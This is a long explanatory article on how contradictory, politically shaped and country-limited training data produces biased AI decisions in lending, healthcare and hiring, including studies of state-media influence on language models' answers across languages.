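# How contradictory, politically shaped and nationally confined training data leads AI to biased decisions in healthcare, finance and employment

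## From training data to decisions about people

Hospitals, lenders and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide whom to treat, whom to lend to and whom to interview. Most of these systems learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The examples include medical records, repayment histories, staff files and very large amounts of text from the internet. People and institutions produced this material for their own purposes, and a model that learns from it can repeat its errors and omissions in decisions about people who had no part in producing the examples.

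Automated decisions are not always worse than human ones. The *Introduction* to Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023) cites a 2002 study in which automated loan underwriting was more accurate than human underwriting and produced smaller racial disparities. But the textbook warns that a decision based on evidence is only as reliable as that evidence.

### Predictive models and language models

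A predictive model works on structured records, the kind that fit in a table with one row per person. Each row holds some features, such as income, age or blood pressure, and a label, which is the recorded outcome that the model learns to reproduce. For a loan, the label might be whether the borrower defaulted. Training finds patterns that connect the features to the label. For a new person, whose outcome nobody knows yet, the model outputs a score. The textbook's chapter *Classification* gives the ideal version of that score as a conditional probability:

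r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x)

Here X stands for the features and Y for the label, which is 1 if the outcome happened. If a loan applicant's score is 0.12, about 12 in every 100 people with the same features default. Real datasets rarely contain enough people with exactly the same features to calculate this number directly, so a model approximates it.

A score becomes a decision when somebody chooses a cut-off. For example, a clinic might treat everyone with a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) above 30 as at risk of diabetes. By using this cut-off, the clinic accepts a pattern of mistakes, because the index overstates tall people's risk.

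The right cut-off depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If both kinds do equal harm, the best cut-off is 0.5, which gives the fewest errors. In lending, the two kinds do unequal harm. Suppose a lender loses £5,000 on a default and earns £500 on a repaid loan. It breaks even when the chance of default is 1 in 11, or about 9%, so it refuses the applicant who scored 0.12, even though 88 in 100 such people would repay. A small error in a score near the cut-off can change the decision.

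Choosing the label requires as much care as choosing the cut-off. Lenders invented the idea of "creditworthiness" to solve a business problem; it is not a trait people have in the way they have a height. If an employer who wants to predict "good employees" uses performance reviews as the label, the model will learn whatever prejudices the reviewing managers had.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build a language model. They collect text from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out harmful material. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from billions or trillions of examples, and it picks up facts, opinions and associations from them. In post-training, developers adjust how the model responds by training it further on selected examples, rewarding answers that human raters prefer, and rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer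 can check, such as mathematics.

A language model can judge applicants without being given labelled records of past loan defaults or successful hires. An employer gives it an instruction, a job description and a résumé, and asks for a judgement. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of doing this. In one, the model chose between two candidates. In the other, it marked each candidate out of 100, and those with the top mark were shortlisted. A mark of 80 can't be read as an 80% chance of success unless someone has checked the marks against later outcomes. Because only the top mark qualifies, a candidate can also miss the shortlist by a single point.

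### Contradiction, shaping and confinement

Suresh and Guttag (2019) argue in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that the phrase "biased data" covers too many different problems to be much use in fixing any of them. Three faults matter most here: training data can contradict itself, be shaped by politics, or be confined to one country.

Contradiction means that sources disagree about the same thing. On English Wikipedia, one article dates François de Bourbon's title of Duke of Châtellerault to 1515, while a table elsewhere dates it to 1492, the year he was born. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, drew 700 facts at random from Wikipedia and confirmed that 23 (3.3%) contradicted another passage. This is a minimum, since their search tool can miss cases.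 The problem is worse on the wider web, where, according to a finding cited in Liu and Roth's (2025) survey *Conflicts in Texts*, 25% of unambiguous factual questions put to Google brought back conflicting evidence.

Some contradictions are not errors. For example, which COVID-19 vaccine "our government" authorised first depends on the country. Labels can also conflict. Liu and Roth give the example of a restaurant comment, "Had to remind him to toast the sandwich", which most annotators marked as negative and a minority as neutral.

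An institution shapes data when it decides what people record or what it later removes. This can be political, as when a government scripts the news, but it is often administrative. US college statistics gained a "multiracial" category only in 2008. Some students who would once have ticked "Black" or "White" could now tick the new box, so the recorded share of Black students could fall without any change in who was enrolled. The Alan Turing Institute's *Bias Mitigation* guide describes a similar problem in children's social care, where a change in legal thresholds partway through a dataset makes older and newer cases hard to compare. AI developers also shape data when they choose what to filter out.

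Training data is confined when it covers one country, institution or system but people use the model somewhere else. ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, took about 45% of its images from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. Suresh and Guttag cite a test in which a model trained on ImageNet recognised bridegrooms less well in pictures from countries such as Pakistan and India than in those from North America and Western Europe. Data can also be confined to a period, since records from Boston 30 years ago do not describe Boston today.

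The main reason to distinguish these faults is that they need different remedies. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses too many women's smiles. She adds photographs of women, and the detector improves. A colleague has a hiring model that rates women poorly, so he adds more records of women, but nothing changes. His labels were people's ratings of candidates, and the added ratings contain the same judgement. Extra data can therefore correct the faults of confined data if it comes from the missing population, but it does little when the people who made the records have shaped them.

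### The chain from source to decision

A fault in a source has to pass through several steps before it affects anyone.

| Step | A bank's default model | An employer's language model | How a fault can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Borrowers repay or miss payments | People write web pages, news and books | Writers disagree, or an authority controls what they publish |
| Record | A credit bureau stores the payments that lenders report | A developer collects and filters text | The form lacks a category, or the collection covers one country |
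| Model | Training connects features to recorded defaults | Pretraining and post-training set the model's responses | One general pattern covers groups that differ |
| Score | A probability of default | A mark out of 100 | Scores are less reliable for people unlike those in the data |
| Decision | The bank applies a cut-off | The employer interviews the top candidates | Staff misread the score or trust it too much |
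| New record | Approved borrowers build repayment histories | Successful candidates receive performance reviews | Rejected people leave no sign that the rejection was wrong |

Decisions about people also affect later training data. When a bank refuses a reliable borrower, it never sees the repayments that would have revealed its mistake, so it trains its next model on data that lacks them.

Past decisions can also distort a record by making a danger look like a protection. The Alan Turing Institute guide describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and scored patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. Hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care as a precaution, which halved their risk of death. The records were accurate, but a hospital that used the scores to decide who could go home would have withdrawn the intensive care that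 kept these patients' death rate low.

Other loops are plausible but less well documented. The textbook suggests that a published forecast of a low house price may put off buyers and so lower the price, but it gives no measurements. Language models create a loop through text, since applicants now use them to write résumés that other models then screen.

Researchers tend to study one stage at a time between training data and decisions. Semnani and colleagues measured contradictions in a source, and Tan and colleagues measured how models score résumés. Neither group traced a fault in the source through to a decision, so findings about sources do not yet show an effect on decisions.

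### Protected attributes and unequal outcomes

A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law restricts discrimination. In the United States, these include race, sex, religion, disability and place of birth. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), whose author works for the US lender Upstart, describes the two kinds of harm that anti-discrimination law generally recognises in fields such as lending. Disparate treatment means using a protected attribute, or a stand-in for it, to make a decision. Disparate impact means that a rule that is neutral on its face has unequal effects on different groups.

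Disparate impact can arise without intent, partly because groups differ in their base rates, meaning the share of each group that has the outcome in question. In the German credit dataset, which fairness researchers often use for testing, 73% of people over 25 have the label "good risk", against 58% of those aged 25 or under. An accurate model with a single cut-off will tend to approve a larger share of the older group. The dataset alone does not show whether the gap comes from how people repaid or how the bank classified them.

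A paired test helps separate a system's response to a characteristic from real differences between applicants. The tester submits two cases that differ in one feature, such as a name or a language, and compares the results. Tan and colleagues used a version of this method, starting from 100 invented résumés and changing only the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Such a test can show that a model reacts to the change, but not how often real applicants lose out, because the tester chose the cases.

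### Why removing a protected attribute is not enough

Deleting race, sex or age from the data before training, which researchers call "fairness through unawareness", prevents direct use of the attribute. However, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) points out that it leaves proxies in place. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for another. The designer may choose it, as when a health system uses the cost of care to represent illness, or it may arise by accident from the data. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose data contains no information about skin colour. The model learns that people in one postcode often default, and the bank refuses loans there. If most residents of that postcode share a racial origin, the refusals fall mainly on that group.

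Deleting the postcode may not help much either, because many weak clues add up to a strong one. Suppose two equally large groups differ by a fifth of a standard deviation on each of many independent measures. The best guess of a person's group from one measure is right 54% of the time. With 100 measures this rises to 84%, and with 400 to 98%. If the deleted attribute helped to predict the label, training will tend to rebuild it from the remaining data because doing so improves accuracy.

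Models can guess a protected attribute, such as gender or race, from the remaining fields more accurately in some datasets than in others. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models scored 0.93 for gender in a common income dataset, 0.79 for age in the German credit data, and 0.68 for race in a set of employment data.

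Images and text can carry the same information in less visible forms. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, standard models learned to predict patients' race from scans, although human experts know of no obvious sign of race in them. For heart ultrasound, however, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports accurate predictions of age and sex but weaker predictions of race. The race predictions did not carry over well between hospitals and seemed to come from other characteristics that differed between the racial groups.

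In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write German résumés from identical profiles under male and female names, then removed the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A simple classifier still identified the gender of the original name for 83% of one model's résumés and 88% of another's, largely because the models used the neutral word *Fachkraft* ("specialist") more often for women. It could barely tell résumés written under German names from those written under Turkish ones. In Tan and colleagues' résumés, by contrast, the languages an applicant spoke were enough to reveal ethnicity, though the team had deliberately chosen stereotypical markers.

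Being able to recover an attribute does not prove that a system uses it. Leininger and colleagues call such leakage a precondition for biased decisions, and the decisions themselves need separate tests. Deletion can also remove useful information. The right medicine sometimes depends on factors that correlate with race, and the length of a credit history helps predict default but also reveals age. A lender that holds no data on race cannot directly check whether it refuses one group more often, so lenders often estimate race from surnames and addresses, which are the same kind of proxies that make deletion fail.

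## What a model learns when its training texts contradict each other

During pretraining, a language model receives part of a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next, regardless of whether the text is true. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to minimize the average penalty over the training text, called the cross-entropy.

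### Why frequencies become probabilities

Suppose that 70% of the texts that answer some question give answer A and 30% give answer B. If the model gives A the probability q, its average penalty on these texts is:

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The average penalty is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is 0.61. A model that gave A a probability of 99% would have almost no penalty on the texts that say A, but such a large one on the others that its average would be 1.39. An even split would average 0.69. The model therefore does best by copying the proportions in the data, and *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (2025) gives the general result that minimising cross-entropy makes the model's distribution equal to the data's. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) point out in *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* that pretraining on contradictory text raises the probability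 of every answer that appears and does not select among them.

Users see only the system's answer. If the system picks answers at random in proportion to these probabilities, A appears in about 70 of every 100 replies. If it always gives the likeliest answer, a method called greedy decoding, A appears in all 100. Many systems have a setting called temperature that allows something in between; at 0.5, for example, the 70/30 split becomes about 84/16. Greedy decoding also turns a 51/49 split into 100/0, so a small change in the training texts can reverse every reply. An organisation that wants identical cases to get identical answers has a good reason to choose greedy decoding, but its staff will then never see the minority answer.

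The frequency argument describes pretraining, and post-training can change the probabilities again. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reprints OpenAI's results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing improves a model's expected score. This scoring may partly explain the worse calibration. A finished model may therefore be more one-sided than the texts it learned from.

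### The same question in two languages

The words before an answer affect its probability, and they include clues such as the language of the question. Suppose a model's training data contains 1,000 texts about a disputed claim:

| Language | Texts | Say A | Say B | Share saying A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900 | 810 | 90 | 90% |
| Another language | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Both | 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 83% |

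A model that assigned A a probability of 83% in both languages would have an average penalty of 0.46. Assigning A 90% in English and 20% in the other language would lower the penalty to 0.34, so training favours learning a separate probability for each language. With greedy decoding, the model then outputs A in English and B in the other language, although 83% of all the training texts on the subject support A.

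*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Gaber, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) tested how far models keep languages apart. The researchers added invented facts, such as the existence of a company that sells silver-plated bicycles, to the pretraining text of bilingual models. They controlled how often each fact appeared in each language, then measured how much training on it in one language helped the model answer in the other. In an English–Arabic model with 360 million parameters, a text in the other language was worth only 0.9% as much as one in the language being tested. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the figure was 5.9%.

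This separation can arise without differences in grammar or culture. Gaber and colleagues also trained a model on two copies of English that were identical except that each had its own set of tokens, and found no transfer between the copies. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained very small models on artificial languages and found that separation was more likely when the language was easy to recognise and helped to predict the content. In the example above, the language predicts the answer very well.

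By a rough calculation, A would overtake B only if each English text counted for more than 8.3% of a text in the other language. At 5.9%, the English texts would add about 48 to the 20 for A and about 5 to the 80 for B, so B would still lead by 85 to 68. Gaber and colleagues reached 12.6%, which would put A ahead, by translating the training text word by word into a shared vocabulary. But they measured recall of undisputed facts, so these figures give only a sense of scale. No experiment described here trained a model on opposing claims in two languages.

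Evidence also suggests that models do not fully separate what they learn in different languages. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) studied OLMo-7B and found that the model's recall of a fact depended mainly on how often the fact appeared in the training data, regardless of language. Some facts that were rare in other languages carried over from English, especially those involving names.

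Trained models give different answers in different languages. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) repeatedly asked four models the same questions and compared the spread of answers. Answers differed most between languages on people's occupations and cities of origin, and least on capital cities. Some of this variation is noise, however. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) found that answers also vary from one run to the next, especially in languages with less training text. A tester who asks a question only once in each language therefore can't tell whether different answers reflect the language or run-to-run variation.

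### Whether correct claims have an advantage

Training might favour right answers even if wrong ones are equally common, because correct answers to a type of problem follow from rules that a model can learn, while mistakes are often haphazard. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data, the errors were random. In another, a single false rule produced every error for a given type of problem.

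The obvious test is to compare the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution. Krestnikov argues that this is misleading when an error can take many forms. Suppose a model has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong and that there are 12 possible errors. It gives the correct solution 50% and each error about 4%. The correct solution wins every comparison, even though the model leans no further towards it than the data does. Krestnikov therefore compared it with all the possible errors together:

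share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(each possible error)]

A model that only reproduces the training frequencies scores exactly 50%.

Correct solutions had a share of 59.0% against random errors in a model with 86 million parameters. This advantage is modest, and much smaller than the one-to-one comparisons suggest, where the correct solution won 87.4% of the time. Three smaller models scored between 18.6% and 44.1% and showed no preference for correct solutions, although the measure is biased downwards for small models because they give probability to strings that never appeared in training.

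Correct solutions had no advantage over solutions that followed a consistent false rule at any size in the main conditions, with shares from 43.5% to 48.8%. These figures are not evidence of a preference for falsehood, because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter on average and shorter strings tend to receive more probability. When Krestnikov used only solutions of equal length, the shares rose to between 46.7% and 49.3%.

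The one exception was a false rule that altered only the first multiplication in a solution and left the later steps correct. It lost out to the correct solutions, whose share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this, so it is still unclear which features let a false rule compete with the truth.

The first version of the work explained the results by compression. One rule takes less space to store than thousands of unrelated mistakes, so training should filter out errors more strongly the harder they are to compress. Krestnikov has since withdrawn this claim because two experiments designed to support it failed to do so. In one, replacing a single false rule with a choice of two raised the correct solution's win rate in one-to-one comparisons from 47% to 79%, but its share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. In the other, giving a false rule more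 numbers to store did not increase the correct share.

The results depended on whether the model could predict the error. In tests on models with 418 million to 3.1 billion parameters, Krestnikov chose each wrong answer in the training data from the same set of possible errors, either at random or by a pattern that the model could learn. The correct share was about 55% with random errors and about 43% with patterned ones. Even with the pattern, the model gave the correct solution more probability than the particular wrong one the pattern selected, and the lower share may reflect less confidence in the correct solution rather than a shift towards the false pattern.

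Frequency had a stronger effect than any of these. When a consistent false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the model favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs. That figure rose to 90% when the rule supplied 80% of the solutions.

These models are small by current standards, and most of the evidence comes from one kind of mathematical text, in which every error can be listed. Krestnikov also ran a related test on Wikipedia paragraphs, replacing names consistently so that "France" always became "Japan". The models did not favour the original text there either. This supports the narrower conclusion that training does not reliably filter out a falsehood that many texts repeat in the same form, as happens when state media outlets follow one script. Whether the same holds for the largest commercial models is unknown.

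### Formal style and spelling

Krestnikov kept the style of right and wrong solutions the same, but on the web, style varies with the source. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) wrote conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. For each person, five texts gave one set of facts in one style, and five gave a different set in another style. They trained an existing model, LLaMA2-7B, on all the texts and checked which set of facts it gave a higher probability.

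When training texts contradicted each other, the model favored facts from newspaper-style texts over those from novel-style texts 64% of the time, and over those from social media posts 61% of the time. It favored correctly spelled texts over misspelled ones 60% of the time, and newspaper and scientific styles about equally. It still favored the newspaper style when the test sentences read like a novel, so it was not simply matching their style.

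Li and colleagues think that models pick up these preferences because some styles agree more often with the rest of the training data. To test this, they added texts that supported the newspaper-style and novel-style claims equally, and the preference disappeared. When nine in ten of the added texts supported the novel-style claims, the preference reversed. This is good evidence that further training can change the preference, but weaker evidence about how it first arose, because the team did not repeat the experiment in pretraining.

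In ordinary text, formality is probably a reasonable guide to accuracy. It can fail when an institution publishes a false claim in formal prose and the people who contradict that claim write informally.

### Where the conflict sits inside a model

A model has what researchers call an internal knowledge conflict when it stores incompatible claims about the same thing. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, tried to find where in a model such conflicts appear. They wrote biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half had two biographies, identical except for one fact, such as the university they attended, and the rest had one each. The team trained one copy of a model on all the biographies and a second copy on a version with the contradictions removed.

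A language model processes text in layers, and researchers can estimate what it would predict if it stopped at each one. In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, both copies grew steadily more certain of their answer until about layer 40. After that, the copy trained without contradictions kept growing more certain, while the other grew less certain as probability moved to competing answers. Pham and colleagues found the same pattern in three other models, with the conflict always appearing in the last few layers.

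They then tried to change the conflicted model's answers by copying internal signals into it from the contradiction-free model, one layer at a time. Changing the most effective layer switched 21% to 67% of answers about invented people, depending on the model, but only 14% to 43% of those about real people and events. Strengthening selected attention heads, which are smaller components within layers, worked better, switching 84% to 99% of answers about invented people and 48% to 78% of those about real people and events.

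One likely reason is that pretraining had already exposed the models to the real-world facts, an unknown number of times and in many contexts. The researchers also found fewer attention heads that supported only one of two competing real-world facts. They found no evidence of a single mechanism for resolving contradictions, though their search could have missed one. They suggest that separate parts of the model retrieve each claim and that the prompt determines which signal is stronger. If so, rewording a question could change the answer even if the model stayed the same.

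The study has important limits. The team added the contradictions by further training instead of finding ones that arose in pretraining. They also intervened only on attention components, although earlier research suggests that other parts of a model help to recall facts too. Locating a conflict does not show which claim is true, so even with a perfect method of switching answers, someone would still have to choose between the claims.

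### Conflicts in the documents a model receives

Many organisations use systems that search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt, rather than relying on what the model learned in training. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, can correct outdated knowledge, but the documents may contradict the model or each other.

A single document often overrides what a model learned, whether or not the document is correct. In *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in ten languages on questions about people, places and other named things. When a model had the right answer and then received a document that contradicted it, it kept the right answer only 13% of the time on average, though this rose to 28% on questions that required reasoning. When it had the wrong answer and received a correct document, it corrected itself 81% of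 the time.

A document's language also affected how persuasive it was, and the effect varied by task. For reasoning questions, documents in languages with plenty of training text were generally more persuasive. For facts about named things, a document in a language related to the question's could outweigh one in a more distant language with far more training text.

When two documents disagree, models are influenced by who published them. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 models on pairs of conflicting claims about invented people and organisations, attributed to invented sources. The models favoured government agencies most, followed by newspapers, and then by private individuals and social media users. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse this order. Extra training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% while keeping at least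 72.5% of the original preference between sources. That preference is useful only if the favoured institutions are reliable, and favouring government sources works badly where the government is the source of the falsehood.

Östling and Kurfalı (2026) tested whether models mention such conflicts in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*. They placed two contradictory sentences in a collection of news articles, such as two different names for the original singer of an invented band, and asked 12 models for the name. GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, gave a single name in all 2,400 tests when the articles totalled about 1,000 words. When they totalled about 25,000 words, it gave both names in 13 of 2,400 tests. No other model gave both names more than 23 times.

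The question asked for the name only, which discouraged any mention of a conflict. When the researchers removed this instruction in a smaller set of tests, models found more contradictions but still missed most of them. The researchers also used the lowest reasoning setting on models that had one. Östling and Kurfalı cite other research in which leading models found about 60% of planted contradictions when explicitly asked to look for them. The failure seems to depend partly on the task, so an employer or clinic that asks for a short answer is more likely to get one that omits a disagreement.

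To measure language bias, Östling and Kurfalı swapped the languages of the two sentences and asked again. In at least 90% of cases, the answer depended on something other than language, such as the form of the name. When it did depend on language, both Chinese and Western models usually passed over the sentence in Russian, although they had no similar difficulty with collections entirely in Russian. Several models also favoured the sentence in the language of the question, so two people who ask about the same documents in different languages may get different names.

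### Errors, outdated facts and genuine disagreement

Ye and colleagues separate plain errors from three other kinds of contradiction. Some claims were true when written. For example, a web page from 2020 names Boris Johnson as the UK's prime minister, while one from 2022 may name Rishi Sunak. Other claims express personal values, such as views on whether to donate blood, and others concern unsettled scientific questions. Sources can also seem to disagree when a question is ambiguous, such as which vaccine "our government" authorised first.

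A good answer would correct an error, give the latest fact with its date, describe the main positions in a dispute over values, and admit uncertainty about an open question. Pretraining turns all four kinds of contradiction into probabilities in the same way. When facts change, this tends to favour the outdated version, because people have had longer to write about, for example, the previous holder of an office than the new one. Where national clinical guidelines differ, the treatment recommended most often on the web may be the wrong one for a particular patient.

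*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes one way to detect that a model's answers are unstable, which is to measure how widely they vary in meaning. It uses DynamicQA, a dataset that separates facts that stay the same, facts that change over time and facts that people dispute. Earlier work with this dataset, which Pham and colleagues cite, found that models were less certain about disputed facts than about settled ones. But a 70/30 split looks the same whether the 30% are mistaken, out of date or part of a reasonable disagreement. Telling these apart requires information about the sources, such as their dates and authors, which pretraining often does not capture.

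The labels used to train predictive models can also contradict each other. If 100 patients have identical records and doctors marked 70 of them as high risk, a model trained with cross-entropy should give such patients a score of 0.7. A cut-off of 0.5 then classifies all of them as high risk, just as greedy decoding gives everyone answer A. Developers can also remove the disagreement before training by asking several people to label each case and keeping only the majority's choice. Liu and Roth cite research in which models trained on such single labels performed poorly on cases that people disagreed about.

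A check for contradictions may miss a bias that the labelers share, as with the hiring model trained on biased ratings. In research that Liu and Roth describe, annotators often marked non-toxic tweets in African American English as toxic, and models trained on those labels flagged posts by Black authors more often.

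## How state-controlled media and political rules shape model answers

A government can influence a language model without owning or regulating it. It can tell newspapers what to print and remove criticism from the web, and AI developers then train models on what is left. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested for this influence in six studies, reported in *State media control influences large language models* in *Nature*. The first five centre on China and the last covers 37 other countries. The researchers accept that each result has other possible explanations, so their case depends on how well the results fit together.

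### State-scripted text in training data

Waight and colleagues collected state-coordinated media, meaning news that a government has scripted or selected for distribution. Their collection included 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had linked to central government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that carries officially approved content. They looked for the same wording in CulturaX, an open training dataset of cleaned web pages with about 189 million documents in Chinese. Two documents counted as a match if the number of five-word sequences they shared passed a threshold. When two research assistants checked pairs just above that threshold, one judged that 86% involved copying and the other 95%.

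About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. The share among documents about football and the weather was close to the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of this text.

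The researchers report that the matching documents outnumber pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia by 41 to 1. This ratio exaggerates the difference because it counts copies of state text anywhere on the web but counts Wikipedia pages only on Wikipedia's own site. When the team searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio was 12 to 1. A match shows only that two pages share wording. Many of the matching pages were collections of unrelated items, and some official phrases are standard in any Chinese text about politics.

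Commercial developers rarely publish their training data, so the team tested whether commercial models had memorised state text. They chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media and gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first half of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. In a sample of web text, the opening words of the state phrases had more varied endings, so these phrases were not simply easier to guess. The models had therefore probably seen this material in training, but memorising a phrase does not show that the phrase affects answers to other questions.

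### Training a model on scripted news

To test for such an effect, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13b, a model that researchers can download and modify and that had been trained on very little Chinese text. They trained one copy on scripted news and another on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length. They trained a third on ordinary Chinese web pages, with state-coordinated text removed. All the copies then had the same post-training, mostly in English. GPT-4o compared their answers to 144 questions about China with those of a copy that had received no extra Chinese text, and picked the answer more favourable to China.

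After training on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer in almost 80% of these comparisons, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the extra text had made no difference. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on ordinary web pages both answered that it is. The copy trained on 64,000 examples of scripted news answered that China is a democratic country.

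Training on ordinary web pages also made the answers more favourable overall, though less so than training on scripted news. The copy trained on web pages described China's local elections as fair and wrongly said the country has a multi-party system. Some of the shift therefore comes from Chinese-language text in general, and scripting adds to it.

The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese. Scripted news also changed answers in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some tokens with Chinese. This fits the earlier finding that models transfer little between languages with separate tokens. Answers in English also shifted, but less.

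Of the six studies, this is the only one that changed the training text and measured the result, so it provides the best causal evidence. The team repeated the experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and reached the same conclusion. But one of the paper's referees objected that commercial models learn from far more varied text, in which state news is mixed with neutral and critical writing. Models also tend to be more influenced by recent training examples, and here the state news came at the end of pretraining. The effect was weaker when the team used Chinese instead of English for the post-training.

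Waight and colleagues agree that the experiment shows a plausible mechanism but does not reproduce how companies train their models. The 80% figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much.

### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models absorb state media in the same way, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. The team put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers to hide the original language, then asked nine research assistants to choose the more favourable answer in each pair. For questions about China, the raters chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For other questions the figure was 52.8%, close to chance, so the model was not more positive about everything in Chinese.

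The team then used language models as judges, which let them test more systems. The Chinese prompt produced the more favourable answer about China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. Several models also described Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for the United States or Britain. One possible reason is that Chinese state media also defends friendly governments.

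Because the questions researchers write may differ from those people ask, Waight and colleagues repeated the test with 822 prompts from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every prompt and question mentioned Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party, and the pattern was the same. A referee had asked for sources beyond WildChat because people who share their conversations may not be typical users.

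About half of the Chinese-language political requests the team examined in the WildChat conversations were for help writing school essays or work documents, and 30% were for information or opinions. A slanted answer can therefore end up in a document that mentions neither the model nor the government behind the original text.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

In the last study, the team tested whether the pattern holds outside China. They chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its official language, so that one government's media policy could affect most of the text in that language. They put about 134 questions per country to four models, in English and in the official language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, a ranking by the campaign group Reporters Without Borders.

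The less free a country's press, the more the models' answers in its own language favoured its government compared with their answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, the language made little difference or the answers in the local language were slightly less favourable. The pattern was much weaker for questions about individual leaders, especially with the Claude models, which tended to avoid judging politicians.

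The results could have depended on using English answers as the baseline, so the team also compared against Spanish and Chinese. The pattern held in every case except Claude Sonnet with Chinese as the baseline. The team also asked about the United States and China in each of the 37 languages. The trend did not appear in those answers, so languages from countries with little press freedom do not produce more favorable answers about every government.

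The models in the *Nature* paper were old by the time it appeared in May 2026, and the researchers repeated their tests on newer ones. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, published by Good Authority, reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 across 38 countries. Messing, one of the researchers, gives a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers in newer models, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This figure uses country averages, and individual answers vary more. Every newer model was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *Model Audit* lists nine such models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3.

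Messing also reports that newer models have memorised far more state media than older ones, but the test had changed. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the newer models could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64 and had instructions to continue the text without comment. The researchers also began to accept a match anywhere in the reply, and a longer reply offers more chances of one. Comparing state phrases with general phrases within the same model is safer, and by that comparison the newer models still complete state phrases at least as often.

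### Other explanations and the conditions for influence

The 37-country study is correlational. Countries with little press freedom may also be poorer, have less text online, or use languages that models handle badly. The result held when the team replaced the index with five other measures of censorship and media freedom, but these don't adjust for wealth or the amount of text.

Post-training may explain part of the gap. If developers focus mostly on English, English answers could become more critical of authoritarian governments while answers in other languages change less. But the comparisons with Spanish and Chinese make it unlikely that post-training explains the whole gap. When a referee called the findings predictable, Waight and colleagues replied that post-training and the sharing of knowledge between languages might well have cancelled out the influence of state media, but had not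 done so.

Propaganda is also hard to separate from censorship and ordinary opinion. Some people in China write favourably about their government by choice, and others do so because criticism is risky. The Llama experiment shows that scripted news has an effect beyond that of other Chinese text, but it did not test the effect of missing critical text, and researchers cannot detect deleted articles by matching phrases.

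On balance, state media control probably contributes to the gap between languages in commercial models. How much of the gap it explains is unknown.

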